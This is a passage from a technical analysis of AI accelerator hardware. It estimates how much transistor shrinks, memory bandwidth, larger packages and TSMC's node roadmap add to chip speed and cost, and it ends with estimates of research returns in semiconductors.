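The researchers compare this with the eightfold gain expected from three doublings of density. They find a gain of 2.1× for a typical mix of other AI programs, and only 1.45× for a language model when the chip moves from 7 to 3 nanometres.

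Memory almost entirely determines the speedup. After the move, the program spends 76% of its time waiting for data. The speedup would reach only about 3.4× even if arithmetic took no time, and would fall only to 2.5× if the clock did not get faster.

The shares in the formula should come from the original 12-nanometre chip, but the researchers calculated the 64% for BERT, a language model from 2018, on a hypothetical 3-nanometre successor to the H100. They also measured BERT on a V100, a real 12-nanometre chip, where it spent 72% of its time on compute, 25% on bandwidth and 3% on latency. With those shares, the formula gives 3.2× instead of 2.9×. The choice of program makes a much bigger difference, as the V100 measurements give 1.7× for the image classifier ResNet-50 and 4.5× for the speech recognizer RNN-T.

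### The check against two real GPUs

The researchers tested the formula on the step from Nvidia's V100, made at 12 nanometres, to its A100, made at 7 nanometres. This is a good test of the effect of smaller transistors because the dies are nearly the same size. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* lists their areas as 815 and 826 square millimetres and reports that the A100 has 2.6 times as many transistors.

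For this check they used the actual 1.7-fold rise in memory bandwidth, from 900 to 1,555 billion bytes a second, but their projection to 3 nanometres keeps bandwidth constant. The last column shows the same step recalculated with constant bandwidth, using the published shares, a compute speedup of 2.6 and a latency speedup of 1.6.

| Program | Measured speedup | Predicted with actual bandwidth | Recalculated with constant bandwidth |
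|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (image classification) | 1.7× | 2.0× | 1.4× |
| SSD-ResNet34 (object detection) | 1.8× | 2.1× | 1.6× |
| BERT (language) | 2.1× | 2.3× | 1.8× |
| DLRM (recommendations) | 1.2× | 1.8× | 1.7× |
| RNN-T (speech) | 2.2× | 2.4× | 2.0× |
| UNET (medical images) | 2.1× | 2.1× | 1.6× |

With the actual bandwidth, the formula works reasonably well for five of the six programs, though its predictions tend to be too high. It fails for DLRM, which spends most of its time on latency, which the researchers model most roughly. With constant bandwidth, its predictions are too low for every program except DLRM. The check therefore supports the formula but not the assumption of constant bandwidth behind the 2.9× result. That assumption implies no improvement on operations that depend only on bandwidth, but the A100 was 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as the V100 on them.

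The A100 also spent a smaller share of its time than the V100 on operations limited by memory bandwidth. The share fell from 53% to 26% for ResNet-50 and from 25% to 17% for BERT. If arithmetic had sped up while bandwidth stayed the same, these shares would have risen. They fell partly because the memory was faster, and probably also because the A100 has a larger cache, which keeps data on the chip that it will soon need again. The A100 has 40 megabytes of cache and the V100 only 6, according to slides from ALCF (2021), a US supercomputing centre. A cache is made of transistors, so shrinking them can reduce a chip's need for bandwidth even if the memory itself stays the same.

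Some of the fall may come from how the researchers sort operations. They count an operation as bandwidth-bound only if it uses more than half the available bandwidth. When available bandwidth rises, an operation can drop below half and move into the latency group, which did grow for all six programs.

### What a shrink is worth with more bandwidth

The researchers kept bandwidth constant because a designer can buy faster memory without moving to a newer node. Circuits that connect a chip to high-bandwidth memory exist even at 16 nanometres. It is therefore fair not to credit logic-chip manufacturers with progress made by memory makers.

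But how much the shrink helps depends on how much bandwidth both chips have. The next table keeps the shares at 26%, 64% and 10% and varies the bandwidth. The last row uses the actual difference in bandwidth between Nvidia's V100, made at 12 nanometres, and one die of its Rubin, made at 3 nanometres, which are the same two nodes as in the model.

| Bandwidth, relative to the original | Speed at 12 nm | Speed at 3 nm | Gain from the shrink |
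|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.0 | 2.9 | 2.9× |
| 2× | 1.15 | 4.7 | 4.1× |
| 10.7× | 1.3 | 9.3 | 7.1× |

Doubling the memory bandwidth makes the 12-nanometre chip only 15% faster, because that chip spends most of its time on arithmetic, but it makes the 3-nanometre chip 61% faster. Shrinking from 12 to 3 nanometres gives a 2.9× speedup with the old memory and 4.1× with the doubled bandwidth. Each improvement increases the gain from the other, so together they give a 4.7× speedup, more than the 3.4× from multiplying their separate gains.

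Therefore, if a chip has many transistors but too little memory bandwidth, its measured performance understates the benefit of smaller transistors. The new circuits can do the arithmetic, but they spend most of their time waiting for data that the designers haven't been able to supply fast enough.

Judging by Rubin, the model's estimate for arithmetic is about right, but its assumption that memory bandwidth stays constant is wrong for Nvidia's products. Each Rubin die does 16 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the V100, close to the modelled 14.5 times, and has almost 11 times the bandwidth. The smaller rise in bandwidth than in arithmetic fits the longer trend in Nvidia's specifications. TPUs followed a similar course, with 16-bit speed rising 50-fold over eight years and memory bandwidth tenfold, by Jouppi and colleagues' figures.

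Nobody knows how well a 12-nanometre chip could use memory as fast as Rubin's, so the 7.1× in the last row is an illustration. Designers also can't add memory bandwidth as easily as arithmetic units. In Google's packages the memory stacks sit along the sides of the compute dies, so smaller transistors don't make room for more stacks if the die stays the same size. Google went from four stacks on the TPU v4 to eight on Ironwood, but Ironwood has two compute dies instead of one.

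This interaction also makes log shares less useful, because in this model the speed of a real program, unlike peak speed, is not a product of factors, so each change's share depends on the order of the changes. A shrink and doubled bandwidth together give a 4.7× gain, and the shrink's log share of that gain is 69% if it comes before the new memory and 91% if it comes after.

A shrink alone would speed up some AI work even less than the model suggests. BERT reads a whole passage at once, whereas a language model that writes an answer token by token uses memory much more heavily. If memory bandwidth limited such a program's speed for 90% of its running time and compute for the rest, moving the same design from 12 to 3 nanometres would make it only 10% faster. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) argues that mainstream GPUs have far more arithmetic capacity than this work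 needs and too little memory. Models that reason at length worsen the imbalance because their outputs are long. *RPU* (2026) therefore proposes a chip for these models that allocates area and power to memory bandwidth before arithmetic.

### A simulated chip at 12 nanometres

*Defying Moore* also examines how far better design could make up for older transistors. The researchers simulated a chip called Galileo, made of many small cores with short vector units, and compared two versions of it with Nvidia's GPUs. Galileo saves area by leaving out structures that a general-purpose GPU needs, such as large register files and circuits for 64-bit arithmetic. Its cores also send data to one another without waiting for a request, which reduces traffic on the chip.

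| | Galileo G7 | A100 | Galileo G5 | H100 (350 W version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
| Area (mm²) | 498 | 826 | 830 | 814 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Power (W) | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| Memory (GB) | 16 | 40 | 32 | 80 |

Averaged over six programs, the G7 is an estimated 2.5 times as fast as the A100 at running trained models and 2.2 times as fast at training them. The two chips have almost equal peak speeds, so nearly all of the G7's advantage comes from keeping its arithmetic circuits busy. A GPU needs to process many inputs at once to use all its circuits, while Galileo also works well on small groups of inputs.

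The lead over the H100 is smaller, at 1.4× for running models and 1.1× for training. The researchers could not match the H100's peak speed at 12 nanometres, because the chip would have been too large for a lithography machine to print. The G5 loses to the H100 on BERT training, which they attribute to the H100's use of 8-bit arithmetic, though they add that a 12-nanometre chip could use that too. The comparison also uses the slower version of the H100, and the full version has 31% more peak speed. If the published results they used came from the slower version, the full H100 would probably beat the G5 at training.

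No factory has made either chip. The Nvidia speeds come from real machines and software, while the Galileo speeds come from a model of how data moves between cores and memory. Real chips are often slower than such models predict because of factors the models leave out.

The area estimates are the hardest part of the claim to achieve. Nvidia's V100, made at the same 12-nanometre node, reaches 125 TFLOP/s on 815 square millimetres. The G7 would do 2.6 times as much on 61% of the area, or 4.2 times as much per square millimetre. Its faster clock, 2.4 GHz against 1.53, explains a factor of 1.6. The other factor of 2.7 has to come from denser or leaner circuits. That may be possible, since the V100 uses some of its area for work other than AI, but only a complete layout would show whether all the parts fit and run at the claimed speed.

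The result makes a reasonable case that GPUs leave a lot of performance unused, but it is weak evidence that a 12-nanometre chip would beat the H100. It also doesn't show that good design makes newer nodes unnecessary. A company with a better architecture would gain more from moving to 3 nanometres than a company with an ordinary GPU. The researchers credit Galileo with halving the bandwidth a program needs. In their formula, this has the same effect as doubling the supply, which increases the shrink's benefit from 2.9× to 4.1×.

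### Redesigning for each node

When designers move a chip to a new node, they normally decide again how much area to give to arithmetic, memory and connections, whereas *Defying Moore* assumes that the design stays the same. *From LLM to Silicon* (2026) simulates this redesign with an automated search that chooses a new architecture for each of seven nodes from 28 to 3 nanometres. The chip is for running language models on devices and stores their weights in memories spread across the chip. In the fitted trend, performance rises as the node label falls, with an exponent of −1.33. Going from 12 to 3 nanometres would therefore raise performance 6.3-fold (4^1.33), on about a third of the area but with 3.5 times the power.

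The gap between 6.3× and 2.9× fits the idea that smaller transistors help more when designers can also rearrange the chip to suit them and rely less on outside memory. But the gap doesn't measure how much redesign adds, because the chips and programs differ and the trend describes operations per second.

More detailed simulations can reduce the guesswork about the transistors. *System-Technology Co-Evaluation of A7 CFET and A10 NSFET Technologies* (2026) compares layouts of the same AI accelerator in two future transistor technologies, the newer of which stacks one transistor on top of another. The newer version took 24.7% less area and did 74% more operations per second per square millimetre. The smaller area alone would give a 33% improvement, so the newer version must also do 31% more operations per second. A full layout includes the wires, whose delays a simple scaling rule can miss.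 But the 74% is a gain in peak speed for a given area, and a program limited by memory access could run almost no faster.

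## How much further shrinking and enlarging chips can go

The B200 gained speed mainly from a second die, and Rubin mainly from smaller transistors. TSMC has announced further increases in both silicon per package and transistor density up to 2029. The planned increase in silicon is much larger, but more silicon also costs more and draws more power.

### What each new node adds

TSMC's newest nodes add much less density than its earlier ones did. Its 7-nanometre node, N7, packed logic (the circuits that compute) three times as densely as its 16-nanometre node, according to TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI*, and no later step has added nearly as much. The figures in the table come from TSMC's own pages, SemiWiki (for N5), AnandTech's *TSMC's Roadmap at a Glance* and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*. TSMC names nodes later than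 N2 in tenths of a nanometre, so A14 comes after N2.

| Step | Newer node in production | Logic density | Density of a mixed chip | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | 2020 | 1.84× | about 1.6× | +15% | −30% |
| N5 to N3E | 2023 | 1.6× | 1.3× | +18% | −34% |
| N3E to N2 | 2025 | 1.2× | 1.15× | +10% to 15% | −25% to 30% |
| N2 to A14 | 2028 | 1.23× | 1.2× | +10% to 15% | −25% to 30% |

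TSMC defines a mixed chip as 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analog circuits, such as those that send signals off the chip. The 1.6× gain for N5 is calculated from the separate gains for these parts.

From N7 (2018) to A14 (2028), the density gains from each step multiply to 4.3× for logic and 2.8× for a mixed chip. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given 32× over those ten years. Logic density is instead doubling about every 4.7 years, and mixed-chip density about every 6.6.

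Power efficiency has improved about as much as logic density. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14* reports a TSMC slide showing 4.2 times the power efficiency and 1.83 times the speed at equal power over the same ten years. Each square millimetre holds 4.3 times as much logic, but each circuit uses a bit less than a quarter of the power, so the heat per square millimetre hardly changes if the clock speed stays the same. Designers who raise the clock speed still run into the heat limit.

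Moving an accelerator such as Rubin from a 3-nanometre process to A14 would fit about 1.5 times as much logic in the same area and roughly halve the energy per operation. At the same clock rate, the new die would do 1.5 times the work on about three-quarters of the power. Its designers could use the remaining power to run a faster clock, but at half the energy per operation, the total gain could not exceed about 2× without more power. A shrink that arrives in 2028 would therefore make each die 1.5 to 2 times as fast, while the fastest Nvidia GPUs have gained nearly 3× in FP16 performance every two years from all sources combined.

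A14 looks fairly secure. By mid-2026, test chips had reached close to 90% of the intended transistor performance, and close to 90% of the 256-megabit memory test chips worked. The next step, A13, is due in 2029 and will save only 6% of the area compared with A14, according to TSMC (2026).

### Why on-chip memory shrinks less than logic

SRAM, the fast memory on a compute die, normally uses six transistors to store each bit. Logic became 1.6 times as dense between N5 and N3E, but an SRAM cell stayed at 0.021 square micrometres, as AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* shows.

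Much of the recent gain in logic density comes from rearranging circuits, which the industry calls design-technology co-optimization. Engineers can sometimes shrink a logic cell by removing a fin of silicon or by placing a contact on top of the gate instead of beside it. TSMC's FinFlex, for example, lets designers mix cells with different numbers of fins. James notes in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* that these techniques recover some density in logic but not in SRAM. Engineers had already stripped down the SRAM cell because a chip contains so many copies of it.

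If neither memory nor analog circuits shrink on N3E, a 60% gain in logic becomes a 30% gain for the whole chip: (0.5 × 1.6) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.2 × 1) = 1.3. This matches the mixed figure TSMC advertises.

Accelerators seem to do better than this mix. Rubin has 62% more transistors than the B200 on about the same area, close to the logic figure. Shrinking does less to help designers keep more data on the die, though. SRAM cells do get smaller again in N2, and TSMC gives their density as about 38 million bits per square millimetre. At that density, one gigabyte takes about 210 square millimetres, a quarter of the largest possible die. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory in stacks beside its die, and no foreseeable shrink would fit that much on the die.

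### New transistors and wires on the back

In a fin transistor, the gate covers three sides of a thin upright fin. Current leaks more easily past a short gate, so N2 replaces the fin with a stack of flat sheets that the gate surrounds completely. This design is called a gate-all-around or nanosheet transistor. AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* explains that designers can also make the sheets wider for speed or narrower for low power. These transistors are a large part of why N2 cuts power by more than a quarter while adding only 15% to mixed density.

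Backside power delivery moves the wires that supply power from above the transistors to beneath them. On an ordinary chip, these wires share the layers above the transistors with the wires that carry signals. Both get thinner at each node, which raises their resistance and wastes voltage. Moving the power wires leaves more room for signals and shortens the route the power takes. TSMC's A16 uses this design. Compared with N2P, an improved N2, TSMC expects 8% to 10% more speed or 15% to 20% less power, and 7% to 10% higher density. The density figure comes from a processor core of ARM's design, according to a paper summary from the VLSI Symposium (2026), so the gain may be larger or smaller for a die full of matrix units.

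Backside power delivery is expensive and gives a one-time gain of about half that of a full node. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* (2025) calls TSMC's method, which connects the back of the chip directly to each transistor, the most complex and costly version. TSMC's A14 node doesn't use backside power, but a version that does, A12, is due in 2029.

### Proposed physical limits

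A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk gave two reasons to expect transistors to stop shrinking within a decade. First, once a transistor is small enough, the energy needed to switch it approaches that of random thermal motion, and it starts to switch by itself. A 2015 estimate put the shortest workable gate at 4 to 5 nanometres, a length the article projected the industry would reach by 2030. Second, lithography, the process used to print chips, has its own limit, which Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's roadmap, expected it to reach around 2029.

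Neither limit is as close as node names suggest. Neighbouring gates are around 50 nanometres apart in N5 and just 6 nanometres closer in N3. Contacts and insulation take up most of the spacing between gates, and engineers will probably have to deal with their resistance and leakage problems before reaching a 4-nanometre gate.

In lithography, half the spacing of the finest printable lines is k × wavelength / numerical aperture. The aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Today's extreme-ultraviolet machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and have an aperture of 0.33, so they can print lines with half-spacings down to about 10 nanometres. The newer "High-NA" machines have an aperture of 0.55 and can reach about 6 nanometres, so Gargini's limit applies to only one generation of machines. TSMC plans to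 adopt High-NA in 2030, when it expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on the company's October 2026 earnings call.

Factories can also print finer lines by exposing the same layer several times. James writes that the original N3 needed this even with extreme-ultraviolet light, which raised its cost. For N3E, TSMC went back to single exposures on some layers and accepted lower density. The industry's roadmap has moved a half-spacing of 8 nanometres from 2028 to 2033, partly because backside power and better packaging bring gains without finer lines. The delay could mean that finer lines have become too hard, or only that other improvements are easier to make first. Either way, shrinking becomes more expensive and slower well before it reaches a physical minimum. Epoch AI's forecast that shrinking would end around 2030 may be right about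 the slowdown even if its reason, a minimum node label, is wrong.

### Whether transistors still get cheaper

Moore's original observation was about cost as well as density, and sources disagree on whether the cost per transistor is still falling. Asterisk, using data from the consultancy International Business Strategies, writes that it stopped falling in 2011 at the 28-nanometre node and has since risen back to levels last seen around 2005. *Defying Moore* reports that it is still falling, though barely after 5 nanometres. Its figures are relative to 12 nanometres, and the last column is the product of the two before it.

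| Node | Published cost per transistor | Wafer price | Area per transistor | Price × area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 nm | 0.62 | 1.69 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 5 nm | 0.52 | 2.11 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 3 nm | 0.50 | 2.62 | 0.14 | 0.37 |

The published costs don't match the published prices and areas. Given the area for 3 nanometres, the cost should have fallen by a fifth from the 5-nanometre node, but the published cost fell by only 4%. The table draws on two sources, and the costs are probably based on a smaller gain in density than the areas are.

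The same ambiguity explains much of the wider dispute. SemiAnalysis, relying partly on rumours, put the price of an N3E wafer about 35% above that of an N5 wafer. At that price, a transistor costs 16% less in pure logic, which became 1.6 times as dense (1.35 / 1.6 = 0.84), but 4% more on TSMC's mixed chip and 35% more in SRAM. If only logic shrinks, cost per transistor falls when logic fills more than about 58% of the new chip. The same node can therefore raise the cost per transistor of a phone chip with large caches and lower that of an accelerator full of matrix units. Rubin's 62% rise in transistors would put it among the chips whose cost per transistor fell.

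Wafer prices also include TSMC's profit. Its gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, so customers paid about three times what the wafers cost to make. A rise in the price per transistor may be due more to the lack of competition at the leading edge than to physics, and a strong competitor could lower the price without any new technology.

### The reticle limit and yield

A lithography machine projects the pattern on a mask (or reticle) onto a wafer one rectangle at a time. The largest rectangle is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, and the H100 already fills 95% of it. High-NA machines can expose only half that area at a time. TSMC plans to move to larger, 12-inch masks in 2031, which could restore the full area.

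Even without this limit, very large dies would be wasteful. Dust and process faults leave defects scattered over a wafer, and a larger die is more likely to catch one. If defects fall at random and each one ruins a die, the share of good dies, called the yield, is

**Y = exp(−area × defect density)**

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an 8-square-centimetre die has a yield of exp(−0.8), or 45%, and a die half that size has a yield of exp(−0.4), or 67%. The next table shows how much silicon a factory has to process to get 16 square centimetres of working chip, roughly the amount in a B200.

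| Die area (cm²) | Dies needed | Yield | Silicon processed (cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 20% | 79 |
| 8 | 2 | 45% | 36 |
| 4 | 4 | 67% | 24 |
| 1 | 16 | 90% | 18 |

Splitting the chip in two saves more than half of the silicon. The saving comes from testing the dies before assembling them, so that a defect wastes one small die instead of the entire chip. Small dies have as many defects in total as a large one, so the chance that four untested 4-square-centimetre dies all work is 0.67⁴, or 20%, the same as for one large die. Further splitting eventually saves little, and every cut needs circuits on both sides to carry data across it.

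Foundries keep their real defect densities secret, so 0.1 is only an illustration. The formula also underestimates how many GPU dies can be sold, because spare cores let Nvidia sell many dies that have defects.

### More dies in one package

To connect dies closely, TSMC mounts them on a layer with very fine wiring, in a process called CoWoS. *Wafer-scale Computing* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares three options for connecting dies. An ordinary organic board is cheap, but its wires are too coarse to carry much data between dies. A silicon layer carries far more data, with less delay and power, but is expensive because it is made in a chip factory. The third option builds up thin metal layers without a full sheet of silicon, and falls between the other two in cost and performance.

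TSMC measures these packages in reticles and now makes them at 5.5 reticles, enough for two full-size compute dies with their memory. Nvidia said in 2025 that a later version of Rubin would have four compute dies. Those alone would fill almost four reticles, so the package would need to be close to the 9-reticle size that TSMC is developing. TSMC plans a 14-reticle package for 2028, with about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a wafer-sized version of 40 reticles for 2029.

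Going from two dies to ten would in theory make a package five times as fast. That is more than twice the gain from moving to A14, and the two gains multiply. But the number of memory stacks would grow more slowly than the number of dies. Google's Ironwood has four stacks per compute die, while TSMC's example for 2028 has two. Stacks sit around the edge of the compute area, and the edge grows more slowly than the area. Unless each stack becomes twice as fast, a ten-die package will have less bandwidth per operation than today's chips, which already wait for memory during much of their work.

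A failure in the last step also wastes more parts when the package is larger. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that more than 98% of TSMC's 5.5-reticle packages come out working. Each failure wastes two tested dies and their memory. In a ten-die package, it would waste ten dies and 20 memory stacks, so TSMC needs to keep the failure rate low while making a product that is harder to build.

TSMC also stacks dies on top of each other. This differs from the stacked transistors of future nodes, which the factory builds on one wafer. TSMC plans to offer A14 dies stacked on A14 dies from 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per area as in stacks of N2 dies. The connections run straight up through the silicon, so they are short and use little power. Stacking fits more transistors into a package without widening it, but it doesn't make them cheaper, since each layer still comes from its own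 wafer. Two stacked compute dies also produce twice as much heat under the same surface as one. Heat is worst for memory, because a hot cell loses its data faster and needs more frequent refreshing, which produces more heat. Stacking therefore suits a layer of cache or wiring under a compute die better than a second compute die at full power.

### Whole wafers

Cerebras, an American company, makes chips as large as a wafer allows. It keeps the wafer whole and prints wires across the gaps between the exposed rectangles, which joins them into one chip of about 462 square centimetres. By the yield formula, such a chip would have about 46 defects and practically no chance of being perfect. The chip still works because Cerebras divides it into hundreds of thousands of small cores and routes data around the bad ones. Tesla instead built its Dojo tile by placing 25 tested dies of 645 square millimetres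 each side by side on a carrier.

*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Cerebras CS-3, which uses a wafer-sized chip, with other accelerators. The CS-3's peak speed is 125,000 TFLOP/s, against 1,979 for the H100 (twice the H100's dense FP16 speed). The Cerebras chip therefore has about 63 times the H100's peak speed on 57 times the area, so speed increased roughly in proportion to area. For the same peak speed, the CS-3's rated power is 0.54 times that of H100s, an advantage that reflects Cerebras's design as well as the size of its chip.

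The larger benefit is in moving data. The CS-3 keeps a model in 44 gigabytes of SRAM spread over the wafer, which it can read about 6,000 times as fast as an H100 reads its memory. When running a small language model for few users at once, the CS-3 took 23% as long per token as the H100. The advantage shrinks with more users, since a GPU's speed then depends less on memory bandwidth. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights needs 140 gigabytes, so it has to be spread over four wafers.

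The wafer's efficiency depends on keeping it busy. Golden and colleagues found that the CS-3 draws 80% of its rated power when idle, while Nvidia's GPUs draw 20% of theirs. A cluster of 32 H100s used as much energy per token as the CS-3 when the wafer was working 34% of the time. If the wafer worked less than that, the GPUs would be more efficient.

### Speed per dollar and per watt

Adding area and shrinking transistors both make a chip faster, but their other effects differ. The table uses the step from N5 to N3E, for which a wafer price is available. It assumes that the chip with smaller transistors keeps the same area and that all clock rates stay constant.

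| Change | Speed | Power | Silicon cost | Speed per watt | Speed per dollar of silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second die, same node | 2× | 2× | 2× | 1× | 1× |
| N5 to N3E, logic only | 1.6× | 1.06× | 1.35× | 1.5× | 1.2× |
| N5 to N3E, mixed chip | 1.3× | 0.86× | 1.35× | 1.5× | 0.96× |

Adding a second die doubles a chip's peak speed, cost and power, so a buyer could get the same peak speed per dollar and per watt from two separate chips. Shrinking the transistors reliably gives more speed per watt, but whether it gives more speed per dollar depends on how much of the chip is logic and on the price of the wafer.

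This rule has exceptions on both sides. Extra area can save power if designers use it to run more circuits at a lower speed. TSMC says A14 offers either 16% more speed than N2 at equal power or 27% less power at equal speed. So running an A14 circuit 14% below its maximum speed cuts its power by 27%, and a chip with 16% more circuits at that lower speed does the same work with 15% less power. This works until the voltage can't fall any further, and each unit of speed takes more silicon.

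The wafer is also a small part of what a buyer pays. About 64 dies of 8 square centimetres fit on a wafer, and 29 of them would work at the yield above. Even at $20,000 a wafer, a rumoured 3-nanometre price that SemiAnalysis disputes, a working die would cost about $700, while an H100 sells for around $26,000. The rest goes to memory, packaging, testing and, above all, Nvidia's margin and development costs. If these other costs didn't double along with the silicon, adding a second die would raise speed per dollar. For most workloads, though, at least the memory has to double too, because the second die would otherwise sit idle waiting for data.

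The best argument for larger packages is that data doesn't have to leave them. Training splits a model over many accelerators, which must keep exchanging results. Hu and colleagues modelled the training of GPT-3 on 16,384 H100s and raised the speed of the links between GPUs from 900 billion to 2 trillion bytes a second. Training became 1.59 times as fast with no additional computing power, though this result is theoretical and assumes groups of 256 GPUs on the fast links. Each edge of a Dojo die already carries 2 trillion bytes a second, because the next die is right beside it. Dies in one large package can therefore train a model faster than the same dies packaged separately.

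Estimates of the energy saved are less reliable. Golden and colleagues report that sending a byte 161 millimetres across the Cerebras wafer takes 34,454 times less energy than sending it between H100s. Their printed formula divides power by time, but energy is power multiplied by time. If they calculated it that way, the ratio is meaningless. Data that stays on silicon certainly takes less energy to move, but how much less is unclear. Better links between packages will narrow the gap. In 2026 TSMC is starting production of optical connections inside the package, which it claims use half the power of optical modules plugged into the circuit board, with a tenth of the delay.

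### Power, packaging and memory in late 2026

On TSMC's October call, the analyst Laura Chen listed what could hold back AI chips: electricity for data centres, high-bandwidth memory, the boards under the packages, advanced packaging and lasers for networks. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, addressed electricity in his prepared remarks. TSMC had sent staff to check data-centre construction and power supply in the United States, and he said the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC has an incentive to sound confident, because it is spending $60 to $64 billion on new capacity this year.

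Where electricity is scarce, speed per watt sets how much computing a site can do, so smaller transistors help but a larger package doesn't. A16 uses less power, but when asked whether power shortages would speed up its adoption, Wei said they would not and that adoption depends on the product. TSMC had scheduled A16 to be ready for production in the second half of 2026, but volumes will follow its customers' release dates.

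Cooling limits the size of a package more directly. At the H100's 700 watts per die, ten dies would produce 7 kilowatts in one package. Cerebras shows that this is possible with a wafer that, by the ratios above, draws about 24 kilowatts, but the wafer is so large that each square centimetre produces less heat than on an H100. The harder part is supplying that much current and removing the heat in an ordinary server rack, which was not built for either.

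Packaging was a bottleneck and may still be one. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) quotes the company's finance chief as saying that demand for CoWoS packaging remains strong and that TSMC is working to meet it. The factories that make the dies are also short of capacity. TSMC is building three more 3-nanometre plants and converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, which it would not normally do for a node that had reached its planned volume. It expects its yearly N2 capacity to more than double in 2027.

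When wafers and memory are scarce, making packages larger means making fewer of them. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and a package with 20 stacks uses 2.5 times as much of it as one with eight. The wafers that supply dies for 100 ten-die accelerators could instead supply 500 two-die accelerators, and the world's total peak speed would be the same. A shrink fits more transistors on each wafer, so it raises that total even when factories can't process more wafers.

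## What past research effort has bought

Chip companies have kept transistor counts rising by doing ever more research. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Rising transistor counts contributed most to past gains in speed, but raising them further may therefore be expensive.

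### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. They divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree to get the number of researchers the firms could have hired with the money. This measure also counts spending on equipment, and it gives less weight to less talented researchers, who earn less. They measured the results of the research by the number of transistors on a processor, which they assumed doubled every two years throughout, or grew by about 35% a year.

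Research productivity is that growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Growth stayed the same while effort rose 18-fold, so productivity fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, halving about every ten years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) kept the 18-fold figure in the version published in the *American Economic Review*. The estimated rise in effort depends on whose research is included.

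| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Fall in productivity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18× | 6.8% |
| Narrow: each firm's spending weighted by the share of its patents in semiconductors | 8× | 4.8% |
| Narrow, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 11× | 5.6% |
| Broad, with the same firms at half weight | 26× | 7.6% |
| Intel only | 347× | 13.6% |
| Intel and AMD | 352× | 13.6% |

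The last two rows are weak evidence about Moore's law. Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so most of the 347-fold rise comes from Intel's own growth. The range from 8 to 26 is better evidence.

The most serious possible error would be leaving out research from the early years, which would exaggerate the rise in research effort. Bloom and colleagues therefore included firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Help from other fields, such as materials science, would have made chip research look more productive, so it can't explain the measured fall in research productivity. A slowdown in Moore's law can't explain it either, because slower growth would mean that productivity fell even further.

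However, their measure of chip density is transistors per chip, which also rises when dies get larger. In Epoch AI's GPU data, larger dies accounted for roughly a quarter of the growth in transistor counts, so the research needed to double density alone may have risen by more than these figures suggest.

### Returns per doubling of effort

Falling productivity doesn't necessarily make further research a bad investment. A more useful measure is the returns to research, usually written *r*:

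**r = doublings of performance / doublings of cumulative research effort**

Effort here means cumulative effort, or all the research done so far, because today's chips build on decades of earlier work. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an *r* of about 5, since transistor counts doubled 21.5 times in 43 years while yearly effort doubled 4.2 times. This calculation uses yearly effort in place of cumulative effort, and the two grow at about the same rate if the growth has been steady for long enough. The narrow measure of effort gives an *r* of 7.2, and the broad one gives 4.6.

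For example, suppose an industry has spent $1,000 billion on research and spends another $50 billion every year. If *r* is 5, the industry has to multiply its total spending by 2^(1/5), or 1.149, to double performance. That takes another $149 billion, or about three years of spending. The next doubling starts from a larger total, so it costs 15% more.

| Returns to research | Cost of first doubling | Time | Cost of second doubling | Time |
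|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $149 billion | 3.0 years | $171 billion | 3.4 years |
| 2 | $414 billion | 8.3 years | $586 billion | 11.7 years |
| 1 | $1,000 billion | 20 years | $2,000 billion | 40 years |

If *r* is 5, doubling this year's research budget makes the first doubling of chip speed take 1.5 years instead of three. It does not make chips 32 times as fast. This assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done in a year, but some will duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiment. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, allows for this by raising each year's research effort to a power of 0.4, so doubling it speeds up progress by only 32%. Bloom and colleagues left such an adjustment out of their main estimate, partly because they expect duplication to matter less when a field grows gradually.

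### From research spending to arithmetic per dollar

The most widely used estimate of *r* for computing hardware comes from Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). He used one of Bloom and colleagues' spending series, adjusted it for inflation and extended it beyond 2015. He measured performance in FLOP per dollar. The table gives continuous growth rates, which are slightly lower than the equivalent yearly increases.

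| Period | Returns (*r*) | Growth in FLOP per dollar | Growth in cumulative research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| Both together, 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| GPUs only, 2006–2022 | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

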